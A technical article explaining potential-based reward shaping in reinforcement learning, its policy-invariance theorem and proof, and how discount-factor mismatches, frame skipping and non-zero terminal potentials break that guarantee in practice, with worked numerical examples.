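# How potential-based reward shaping loses its policy invariance in practice

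## 1999: the theorem and the conditions it needs

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designer adds an extra reward to the one that defines the task, to hint at which situations are promising. The designer computes this extra reward with a formula that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the formula and proved this guarantee in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but it relies on several assumptions, each of which ordinary training code can break.

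### Rewards, returns and values

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. The reward function gives a number for each step from s to s′ under action a. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Some tasks end when they reach a terminal state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, model a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with zero reward at every step.

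A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on, and collects a reward at each step. The return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of those rewards:

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and V∗ and Q∗ are its value functions. An agent that had Q∗ would need no planning at all, since it could take the action with the highest Q∗ in each state. Q∗ satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value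 of the next:

Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′ and the expectation E over the next state s′.

The agent usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate values from experience. In temporal-difference learning it does so after every step. It compares its old estimate V(s) with the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next state, and the difference is the temporal-difference error:

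δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

It then moves V(s) a little in the direction of δ. Using V(s′) in place of the rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping, because the learner improves one estimate with another. An actor-critic method learns both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). When the critic's δ is positive, the step went better than expected, so the method makes that action more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method.

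### Sparse rewards

Temporal-difference learning needs some reward to start from, and many tasks give none until the end. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) train agents on a typical example, a small grid world. The agent starts in one corner, has 324 steps to reach the opposite one, and receives a reward only if it gets there. An untrained agent moving at random can go through many episodes without a reward, and until it receives one, it cannot tell good moves from bad ones.

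Animal trainers have the same difficulty, and the word "shaping" comes from them. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) uses the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the dog to do the whole task may wait forever, so they first reward it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

Programmers who copied this with simple bonuses found that an agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly without finishing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the best-known case. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

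### The theorem and its proof

Ng and his co-authors tied the bonus to states. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. For a step from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the task's own reward, the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

F is usually positive for a step to a more promising state and usually negative for a step back. The theorem is that an MDP with reward R and the same MDP with reward R + F have exactly the same optimal policies, a property called policy invariance. This holds however poor Φ is. Parr points out that a terrible potential can slow learning and misdirect exploration, but it does not change the optimal policy.

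The reason is a cancellation. Take a trajectory of T steps, from s_0 to s_T, and add up the discounted shaping rewards. Each step t contributes γ^t times F, which is γ^(t+1) Φ(s_{t+1}) − γ^t Φ(s_t). Collect the positive parts and the negative parts separately:

positive: γΦ(s_1) + γ²Φ(s_2) + … + γ^T Φ(s_T)

negative: Φ(s_0) + γΦ(s_1) + … + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1})

Every potential from s_1 to s_{T−1} stands once in each line with the same weight, because the agent arrives in each of these states and also leaves it. These terms cancel, which is what mathematicians call telescoping. Two terms are left over, the last of the upper line and the first of the lower one. If G is the original return and G′ the shaped return, then

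G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

This holds for any finite trajectory and any potential. The term γ^T Φ(s_T), which remains at the end of the trajectory, is called the boundary term.

A chain of three states illustrates the cancellation. The agent starts in A, can move between A and B, and can move from B to the terminal goal G. Reaching G earns a reward of 10, all other steps earn 0, and γ is 0.9. Let the potential be −6 in A, −3 in B and 0 in G. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−3) + 6 = 3.3 for the step from A to B, 0.9 × (−6) + 3 = −2.4 for the step back from B to A, and 0 + 3 = 3 for the step from B to G. An agent that goes straight to the goal collects a discounted shaping reward of 3.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 6. One that goes back to A once before finishing collects 3.3 − 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.729 × 3 = 6. The table compares this with a naive bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal and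 nothing for a step away.

| Path | Original return | Discounted sum of F | Shaped return | Return with the naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | 9.00 | 6.00 | 15.00 | 14.70 |
| A, B, A, B, G | 7.29 | 6.00 | 13.29 | 14.91 |
| A, B, A, B, … for ever | 0.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 15.79 |

The naive bonus reverses the order of the three paths, so the best policy is now to move back and forth between A and B forever. Shaping with a potential adds 6 to each path's total and leaves the order unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that single steps in a loop can still give a positive reward. Here the agent gets 3.3 each time it moves from A to B, but it cannot raise its discounted total by going round the loop again.

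The last row depends on the loop having no end. Stop it after ten steps, with the agent back in A, and the boundary term is 0.9^10 × (−6), about −2.09, so that the shaping rewards add up to 3.91. After fifty steps the boundary term has shrunk to −0.03. In general, if no potential is larger in size than some fixed number B, the boundary term cannot be larger than γ^T B, and with γ below 1 this goes to zero as T grows. An infinite trajectory therefore has

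G′ = G − Φ(s_0).

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential-based shaping with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. They treat the shaping reward F as a discounted version of a gradient and the return as a line integral along the trajectory.

Now average over all the trajectories that a policy can produce from a state s. The shift is the same for each of them, so V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s). Fixing the first action changes nothing in the argument, which gives

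Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that shaping does not change which action is best in any state, because the potential Φ(s) depends only on the state. Shaping therefore raises or lowers the Q-values of all actions in a given state by the same amount.

Klassen sets out a second route to the same result, which is closer to what a learning algorithm does. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and subtract it again:

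Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are R + F, the shaped reward. Q∗ − Φ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped MDP and must be its optimal Q-function. Without discounting (γ = 1), the boundary term no longer shrinks, and the theorem instead requires that every policy eventually reach an absorbing end state, from which no further reward is possible, and that the potential of that state be zero.

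The same substitution works for an actor-critic method. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has learned V − Φ in place of V, the potentials drop out of the temporal-difference error:

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = δ.

Once the critic fully accounts for the potential, it therefore gives the actor the same signal as it would without shaping, so shaping can help only before that point. They add that the two signals are exactly equal only if terminal states have zero potential, the code bootstraps correctly when an episode reaches its time limit, and nothing normalises the reward.

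The algebra also indicates that V∗ would be a good potential, because setting Φ = V∗ makes the optimal values of the shaped task zero everywhere. In the three-state chain, V∗ is 9 in A and 10 in B. With these potentials, the step from A to B has a total reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, the step from B to G has 10 − 10 = 0, and the wrong step from B back to A has −1.9. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore behave optimally. Nobody has V∗ before solving the task, so designers approximate it. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and each step has a reward of −1, Ng and his co-authors used the negative of the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. They claim in their abstract that potentials built from distances and subgoals substantially reduce learning time.

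### The ranking of all policies

Policy invariance, as the theorem has it, concerns only the best policies. The identity behind it gives more. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π over the distribution of starting states. Then

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s_0)],

and the last term is one number for all policies, because, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) puts the point, the policy does not affect the initial state. Shaping keeps the whole ranking from best to worst, and it keeps the distances as well: a policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.5 in the shaped task falls short by 0.5 in the original one. For practice this matters more than the statement about the optimum, since a nearly optimal policy is what a designer can realistically hope for.

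Shaping shifts every policy's average return by the same constant when the policies share a start distribution, but the shift in a single episode depends on where it starts. If the agent in the chain is equally likely to start in A or B, going straight to the goal earns 9 from A and 10 from B, an average of 9.5. Shaping adds 6 to an episode from A and 3 to an episode from B, which raises the average to 14. The average for shuttling forever rises from 0 to 4.5, so the gap between the two policies stays at 9.5. Shaping can still change which of two episodes has the higher return. The episode from B earns more than the one from A before shaping, 10 against 9, but less afterwards, 13 against 15. This reversal can affect a method that compares raw episode totals from different starts, but not one that compares policies over the same starts.

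The converse of the identity also holds. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if two reward functions give returns that differ by the same constant k for every trajectory from a state s, then potential shaping with Φ(s) = −k turns the first into the second. Within a single MDP with known transition probabilities, a few other changes also preserve the ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the complete list: potential shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of the same action without changing that action's average reward.

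### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form may lead to a suboptimal policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". The converse applies when the designer does not know how actions change the state. For each bonus that does not come from a potential, there is some MDP in which it changes the optimal policy, but it may be harmless in the MDP at hand. In the three-state chain, for example, a naive bonus of 1 instead of 3 is harmless, because going straight to the goal then earns 10.9 and shuttling for ever earns only 5.26. Jenner and colleagues observe that the 1999 proof requires every transition to be possible, which in a grid world includes jumps between distant cells. They prove the converse under a much weaker assumption, that wherever two different states can follow a given state, two different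 actions are available that could lead to them. So if a designer knows that the task is a grid but not where the walls are, a potential-based bonus is still the only additive bonus guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

### The conditions

The theorem concerns an abstract decision problem, and its guarantee applies to a trained agent only if six conditions hold. Bahrpeyma distinguishes the 1999 theorem, which covers discounted tasks that never end, from qualifications that became explicit later, including the second condition below.

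1. The potential is bounded. With finitely many states this is automatic. For a counterexample, take an endless row of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with Φ(n) = (1/γ)^n. An agent that walks outwards for ever receives a shaping reward of exactly 0 at each step, and one that stays in state 0 receives γ − 1 at each step, which adds up to −1. The boundary term of the walker never shrinks, and shaping has given walking an advantage of 1 that the task did not contain.

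2. The end of an episode is harmless. The boundary term has to be the same for all policies, and the usual way to ensure this is a potential of zero in every terminal state, which Skalse and colleagues write into their definition of a potential. (Grześ gave the counterexample for non-zero terminal potentials in 2017.) If episodes stop after H steps in states with different potentials, policies can change places. From the inequality in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), a better policy stays ahead of a worse one only if its lead in the original return is larger than what the worse one gains on it through the expected boundary term.

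3. The γ in F is the γ of the learner. The learner weights the arrival in s_t by γ^(t−1) and the departure from it by γ^t, and the two potentials cancel only because F multiplies the first of them by the same γ. If F uses another factor g, a remainder of γ^(t−1) (g − γ)Φ(s_t) stays behind for every state along the way, and the sum depends on the path again. Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes skip the discount in F altogether.

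4. The rewards reach the learner unaltered. The cancellation depends on exact sizes. In the chain, a program that clips all rewards to the range from −1 to 1 turns the 3.3 for a step forward into 1 and the −2.4 for a step back into −1, and the shaping rewards no longer add up to 6 on every path. Multiplying all rewards by one fixed positive number does no damage.

5. The potential does not depend on the learner's choices. Φ is a function of the state, fixed before training. If it changes while the agent learns, a state can have one potential when the agent arrives and another when it leaves, and the pair fails to cancel. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may vary with time as long as both entries use the number that is current at that moment. That result does not extend, in the original MDP, to a potential computed from the learner's own value estimates or its current policy.

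6. The learner reaches the optimum. The theorem equates the solutions of two problems and leaves open whether a given algorithm finds either of them, how fast, and where it ends up if it stops early. (For simple learners that store their Q-values in a table, Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping amounts to a different choice of initial values.) *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests PPO on a trading game with a known solution and uses the exact optimal values as the potential, which is the best choice that the theory has to offer. All episode returns shifted by one constant, so the ranking of policies was intact. In five pairs of training runs, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and it helped in three pairs out of five. Five pairs are too few to rule out a real gain, but even with an ideal potential the shaped agents did not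 reliably find the optimal policy.

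## The 2000s: discount factors that do not match

The third condition of the theorem requires the shaping reward and the learner to use the same γ. Programmers have a reason to drop γ from the shaping reward, because the correct formula can penalize an agent for moving closer to the goal or reward it for standing still. These rewards look wrong but do not change the optimal policy, whereas attempts to remove them can change it.

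### Progress and the per-step term

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is the change in potential, which measures progress. The rest is the per-step term, which the agent receives even when it makes no progress. Since γ − 1 is negative, this term has the opposite sign to the potential. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state of potential 10 loses 0.1 per step, and one that stays in a state of potential −10 gains 0.1 per step.

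Over a whole trajectory, these small shaping rewards add up to the total the theorem requires. An agent that waits forever at a potential of 10 loses 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + …, which comes to 10. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s_0) = 10 from the return of every other infinite trajectory that starts there. In the grid world of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. An agent that never leaves the start receives 0.01 per step, and its discounted total after 324 steps is 0.96. An agent that reaches the goal receives exactly 1, and the difference of 0.04 is the boundary term.

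Without discounting, the agent that never moves collects 324 × 0.01 = 3.24. One that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 from shaping and 0.94 from the task, or roughly 2.04. A programmer who plots undiscounted episode totals therefore sees the stalled agent ahead, although the successful agent has the higher discounted return.

### Small gains that cost reward

The per-step term can outweigh the progress. Grześ and Kudenko (2009), in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for a conference in Miami Beach that December, described the effect. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with it and write out the inequality. If the potential is positive and rises by a small amount δ, the shaping reward is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative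 whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

With Φ(s) = 10 and γ = 0.99, the potential must rise by more than about 0.10 for the shaping reward to be positive. An agent that moves from 10 to 10.05 has made progress, yet its shaping reward is 0.99 × 10.05 − 10 ≈ −0.05. When potentials are negative, a loss of potential smaller than |Φ(s)|(1 − γ)/γ earns a positive reward, so a move from −10 to −10.05 earns about +0.05.

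The threshold grows with the size of the potential. A positive potential is largest near the goal, so the wrong signs appear there, while a negative potential produces them far from the goal. (Müller and Kudenko's comment places them at the opposite ends, which does not fit their inequality for positive potentials.) Grześ's doctoral thesis, *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* (2010), lists the rewards for a chain in which the goal is 16 steps from the start, the potential changes by 1 per step and γ is 0.9. Four rows of that list show the pattern. "Forward" is the step from the state towards the goal, and "back" is the reverse of that step.

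| Steps from the goal | Positive potential: forward | Positive potential: back | Negative potential: forward | Negative potential: back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −1.9 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −2.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

Within any one state, a step that raises the potential by δ still earns γδ more than standing still, whatever the signs are. An agent that has tried all the actions and compares them correctly will not be misled, so the shaping itself is not at fault.

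When an agent starts learning with all its Q-values at 0, a negative reward moves an action below the untried ones, and a positive reward moves it above them. Grześ tested this with Sarsa, a temporal-difference method that learns the Q-values of the policy it is following. His agents walked along chains of different lengths, with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and a 20 per cent chance that a move would go the wrong way. On a chain of 32 states, the negative potential worked better than the positive one. On 40 states, the negative potential did very well at first, but after about 200 episodes the agent's paths began to grow longer. On longer chains, the agent wandered for millions of steps without finishing.

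The formula predicts a failure at about this length. For an agent n steps from the goal, a step back earns a shaping reward of 0.05n − 0.95. When n is above 39, that exceeds the step cost of 1, so both directions look better than the table's starting value of 0. The agent then goes back and forth far from the goal. Starting the table at higher values, such as 100, let it reach the goal again. Müller and Kudenko later corrected the signs by shifting the potential by a constant. Researchers have since measured loops in PPO agents too.

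Grześ also tried a more direct repair, setting the shaping reward to 0 whenever the agent stayed in the same state and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. This did not fix the problem with the negative potential, and it created a new one with the positive potential. In a large maze with γ = 0.95, very long looping episodes appeared after about 900 episodes of training. This probably happened because a step forward from a potential of 50 earns 0.95 × 51 − 50 = −1.55, while a move into a wall earns 0 with the repair. The agent can therefore avoid the negative rewards by walking into the wall indefinitely. Grześ concluded that the penalty for staying put should remain.

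### Two different discount factors

Leaving γ out of F removes the per-step term everywhere, and this changes the task. Let F use a factor γ_s while the learner discounts with γ. Then

γ_s Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is correct shaping. The last term is the remainder from the third condition, and over an infinite trajectory it adds up to

(γ_s − γ) [Φ(s_1) + γΦ(s_2) + γ²Φ(s_3) + …].

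A designer who uses the wrong discount factor therefore adds a second reward at every step, proportional to the potential of the state the agent enters. If γ_s is larger than γ, the agent gains by spending time in states of high potential.

Suppose that an agent is one step from a goal worth 1, that γ is 0.99, and that the potential is 10 where the agent stands and 0 at the goal, as is usual for terminal states. With correct shaping, finishing gives 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. Waiting gives −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −10 if the agent waits forever. Finishing is better by 1, as in the original task. If the designer leaves the discount out of the shaping term, so that γ_s = 1, finishing still gives −9, but waiting gives 10 − 10 = 0 at every step, so the best policy is to stand next to the goal forever.

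A mismatch smaller than 0.01 is enough. In this example, waiting gives the higher shaped return when (γ_s − γ) × 10 exceeds 1 − γ, which happens when γ_s is above 0.991.

| γ_s in the shaping reward | Return for finishing | Return for waiting for ever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −9 | −20 | finish |
| 0.99 (correct) | −9 | −10 | finish |
| 0.991 | −9 | −9 | tie |
| 0.995 | −9 | −5 | wait |
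| 1 | −9 | 0 | wait |

Negative potentials reverse the incentive. With γ_s = 1 they penalize the agent for every step it spends away from a state of potential 0, so it gains by ending the episode quickly, even by failing the task. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is 50 steps from a goal worth 1, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and a pit beside the agent ends the episode with no task reward. Terminal states have potential 0, so jumping into the pit earns 50 at once. Walking to the goal earns 1 per step, or 39.5 after discounting, plus 0.61 for the goal itself, so the agent jumps into the pit. Correct shaping, with γ_s = 0.99, would have given 50 for the pit and 50.61 for the goal.

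### Grześ's case for leaving out the discount

Grześ knew that using the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) loses the guarantee of policy invariance. A theorem in his thesis shows this, with the same leftover term written as (1/γ − 1) times the expected sum of γ^t Φ(s_t) from the first step on. He still proposed the form as a practical way to learn faster. He argued that agents don't reach the optimum in large tasks, and that a fairly good policy learned quickly may score higher on the original task than the one the agent would have learned without shaping.

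Some of his results support this. On the 40-state chain, where the correct form with a negative potential had become unstable, the undiscounted form gave the same speed-up with either sign of potential. It also converged with both signs on a 128-state chain and helped equally with both in a 25-by-25 maze. But in the largest maze, which has a dead end near the straight line to the goal, the agents became stuck in one corner, in some runs from the first episodes and in others after a few hundred.

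Grześ blamed the dead end and the straight-line potential that led into it, but the missing discount may also have contributed. To leave a dead end, the agent has to give up potential now and regain it later, and the learner discounts the later gain. If each step changes the potential by 1 and γ is 0.95, a retreat of 14 steps loses more than a later advance of any length can recover. At γ = 0.99, this happens at 69 steps. With correct shaping, the retreat loses nothing in the discounted total.

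Unlike the agent in the waiting example, the agents in the successful runs also did not face a drop to zero potential on the last step, because the goal in his tables keeps the highest potential, 16 on the 16-step chain. This protects an agent with a single goal, but it breaks the second condition, which causes other errors when there are several ways to finish.

He also wrote that when γ is close to 1, the leftover is small and the resulting policy is very close to the original. This holds for short paths. With γ = 0.999 and a potential of 10 throughout, the leftover after 20 steps is about 0.2. But for an agent that waits forever, the factor 1 − γ multiplies a sum that approaches Φ/(1 − γ), so the leftover approaches Φ. In the waiting example Φ is 10, so the leftover is still 10 when γ is 0.999 or 0.9999.

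Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved the theorem in a second way that shows where γ is needed. The proof treats choosing a policy as a linear program, an optimisation whose objective and constraints are all linear. The variables λ(s, a) are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. A conservation law requires that, for each state, the total of λ over its actions equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the inflow, meaning the visits that arrive from other states or from the state itself.

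Weighting F by these visits gives what shaping adds to the objective. In this sum, each potential Φ(s′) appears once with a plus sign, multiplied by γ times the inflow into s′, and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the total of λ in s′. By the conservation law, these two multipliers differ only by the probability of starting in s′, so shaping adds the negative of the average starting potential, which does not depend on λ. Without γ in F, the first multiplier is the inflow alone, the conservation law no longer applies to it, and a multiple of λ stays in the objective. Grześ remarks that alternatives such as Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would preserve the policy only if the designer fitted the shaping reward to the transition probabilities, for instance so that its expected value is the same for every action in every state. The undiscounted difference is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the policy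 in discounted tasks in general.

### How mismatches get into code

The simplest source of mismatch is a "progress reward", in which the programmer pays the agent for the distance it has covered since the last step and leaves out γ. Language models that write reward code do this too. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude models and a DeepSeek model write Python reward functions for PPO agents, most of which trained with γ = 0.99 in small grid worlds. They note that the generated rewards "do not enforce the discount correction" and therefore carry no guarantee of policy invariance. On a task with a key and a locked door, success rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent after several rounds of revision. On a task with a gap in a strip of lava, a reward function written in a single attempt lowered success from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent. These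 figures do not isolate the effect of the missing discount, because the generated functions also contained bonuses and penalties that do not come from a potential.

Another source of mismatch is a γ that the programmer types into a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the learner. The learner reads its own γ from a separate settings file, and nothing forces the two to agree. Suppose the wrapper uses γ_s = 0.99 and the learner uses γ = 0.995. Because γ_s is smaller than γ, positive potentials add a penalty at every step. Suppose also that the agent is 30 steps from a goal with a reward of 1, and that the potential is 10 all the way there. After discounting, the goal reward is 0.86 and the leftover penalties total 1.35, so the agent does better to end the episode at once with no reward, if it can.

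The two factors can also stop matching after a correct start. A search over settings may try several values of γ for the learner while the wrapper keeps the old one. Each run then optimises a differently distorted task, so comparing the runs no longer measures the effect of γ alone. Some training schedules raise γ gradually. If the learner starts at 0.95 while the wrapper uses the final value of 0.99 from the beginning, waiting in the example above is worth −2 at first, compared with −9 for finishing. The agent has an incentive to learn to wait, a behaviour it must later unlearn. Changing both factors together avoids this, but a learner that reuses stored experience must also recompute the stored shaping rewards, since they were calculated with the old γ.

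### Frame skipping

Many programs let the agent choose an action only every few frames and repeat it in between. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as a form of open-loop control, in which the program carries out a fixed sequence of actions without checking the state between them. Frame-skipping has helped learning in experiments on a variety of tasks, partly because the agent has fewer decisions to make in each task.

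Frame skipping causes a mismatch when the code computes F at every frame, adds up the results without discounting, and hands the learner the sum as the reward for one step. For a block of k frames from s_0 to s_k the sum is

γΦ(s_k) − Φ(s_0) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s_1) + … + Φ(s_{k−1})].

The first two terms are correct shaping for one decision of the agent. The remaining term is −(1 − γ) times the sum of the intermediate potentials. The programmer has used the right γ in every line, and the error arises only because the program shapes the rewards before adding them.

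The effect can be large. The agent is again one frame from a goal worth 1, but its current state now has a potential of −10, with γ = 0.99 and blocks of four frames. Finishing earns 1 + 10 = 11. Waiting earns 0.1 per frame, or 0.4 per block. Because the learner discounts once per block, waiting forever is worth 0.4/0.01 = 40. Without frame skipping, it would be worth 10, and the agent would finish.

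One repair is to compute F once per decision, from the state in which the agent chose its action and the state in which it chooses the next. The other is to discount within the block. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) gives the standard formula for options, which are actions that last several steps. The formula weights the rewards inside an option by 1, γ, γ² and so on, and multiplies the value of the state after k steps by γ^k. The shaping rewards in the block then add up to γ^k Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_0), because the intermediate potentials cancel. The first repair discounts per decision and the second per frame, so they define slightly different tasks, but shaping preserves the optimal policy in each.

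### Policy gradients without the γ^t weight

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly in the direction that should raise the return. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the exact formula weights the update at step t by γ^t. Common implementations still discount the rewards that follow each step but omit this weight, so late steps count as much as early ones.

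Dropping γ^t from the policy-gradient update does not by itself stop the potentials from cancelling. Correct shaping still shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, apart from the boundary term, and such a shift does not change the update on average. Dropping γ^t changes how much each state counts, but it does so with or without shaping, so the expected update is the same in both cases.

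The danger arises when code also drops the discount from the returns and judges actions by plain episode totals. The learner's γ is then effectively 1. If F still contains 0.99, the per-step terms add up without limit as the episode gets longer, as in the grid world above, where standing still collected 3.24 and success only 2.04. An agent trained on those totals would have an incentive to stand still.

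### Tasks without a discount

For a learner that optimises an undiscounted objective, such as the average reward per step over an endless run, γ_s = 1 is the correct choice. The shaping rewards Φ(s′) − Φ(s) over T steps add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), so if the potential is bounded, their average per step goes to zero as T grows. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this form and states that its key property is keeping the expected total reward around a loop the same.

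Its example is a task with two states, s_1 and s_2, where staying in s_2 gives the highest average reward, 1 − β. In each state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the other state with a small probability ε. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, so the agent cannot tell from a single step which is better. The designer sets the potential to 0 in s_1 and to (α − β)/(2ε) in s_2, where α > β. Trying to move then earns an expected extra (α − β)/2 in s_1 and loses the same amount in s_2. Because ε cancels, the expected shaping reward is the same however rarely the move succeeds.

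Episodic tasks with γ = 1 also need the plain difference in potentials. Grześ repeated his linear-programming argument for these tasks and found that every potential cancels except those of the goal states, which must therefore all be equal.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) handles the end of the episode differently. The method infers a reward function from expert demonstrations, then searches for a potential that lets new agents learn quickly from that reward, by trying random variations and keeping those that work. The objective is the undiscounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps H, and the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). On the last step, the method treats the agent as if it returned to its starting state s_1, so the final shaping reward is Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_H).

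With potentials of 2, 5 and 9 along a three-step episode, the shaping rewards are 3, 4 and −7, which add up to zero. The shaping rewards sum to zero on every path, so each policy keeps its original return, without the usual shift by the starting potential. This result depends on adding the rewards without discounting. A learner that discounted the same rewards with γ = 0.99 would get 3 + 3.96 − 6.86 = 0.10, and this remainder would again depend on the path.

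## 2008 to 2017: terminal states with non-zero potential

In most training programs, an episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, and the agent keeps the shaping reward for its last step. If terminal states have different potentials, this reward gives the agent a reason to prefer one ending over another that isn't part of the original task. Grześ described this problem in his 2010 thesis, along with a fix that turned out to be incomplete, and published a complete fix in 2017.

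### Goal states in the 1999 paper

Ng and his co-authors gave undiscounted tasks a single absorbing state with a potential of 0 and let discounted tasks run forever. In Klassen's account, the formula for F applies to steps out of every state except the absorbing one.

A discounted task with a goal fits the proof if the agent stays in the goal forever, as in Skalse and colleagues' model of a terminal state. The agent then receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(g) on each step from the goal g to itself. Discounted to the moment of arrival, these rewards sum to −Φ(g). If the agent arrives at step N, they are worth −γ^N Φ(g) from the start of the episode, which exactly cancels the boundary term γ^N Φ(g) it has collected by then. The theorem therefore holds for any goal potential, provided the agent stays in the goal and keeps receiving these rewards. If a program resets the environment on arrival,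 the agent keeps the boundary term because it never receives the later shaping rewards that would cancel it.

Grześ remarks that the 1999 paper restricts the shaping rewards for leaving a goal, where the agent no longer acts, but does not address the goal's potential, which is part of the shaping reward for reaching it. This criticism is slightly unfair in the undiscounted case, for which Klassen lists zero potential as a condition. But the paper's model has only one absorbing state, so the question of terminal states with different potentials could not arise.

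In *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) adapted shaping to model-based agents, which estimate how their actions change the state and plan with that estimate. Their notation makes the problem easy to see. They wrote a trajectory as s̄ = s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ..., with return U(s̄) before shaping and U_Φ(s̄) after it. Their argument for policy invariance used infinite trajectories. Grześ ended the trajectory at a state s_N, after which no action follows, and so derived the telescoping identity with its boundary term, γ^N Φ(s_N).

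The boundary term can change which policy is best, because the state in which an episode ends, s_N, depends on the agent's earlier actions. The other leftover term, −Φ(s_0), is the same for all policies that start in s_0.

### Two goals

The counterexample has three states. From a state with potential 0, the agent can step to goal g1 for a reward of 0 or to goal g2 for a reward of 100. The designer has badly misjudged the goals, giving g1 a potential of 1000 and g2 a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are as follows.

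| | Goal g1 | Goal g2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential | 1000 | 10 |
| Shaping reward | 0.9 × 1000 − 0 = 900 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Shaped reward | 900 | 109 |

An agent trained on the shaped rewards goes to g1 and earns nothing in the real task. It prefers g1 whenever 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, or γ > 10/99 (about 0.101). Almost every discount factor in use is far above that. Without discounting, as Grześ computed in the thesis, the comparison is 1000 against 110. All of this happens with the correct formula for F and the right γ.

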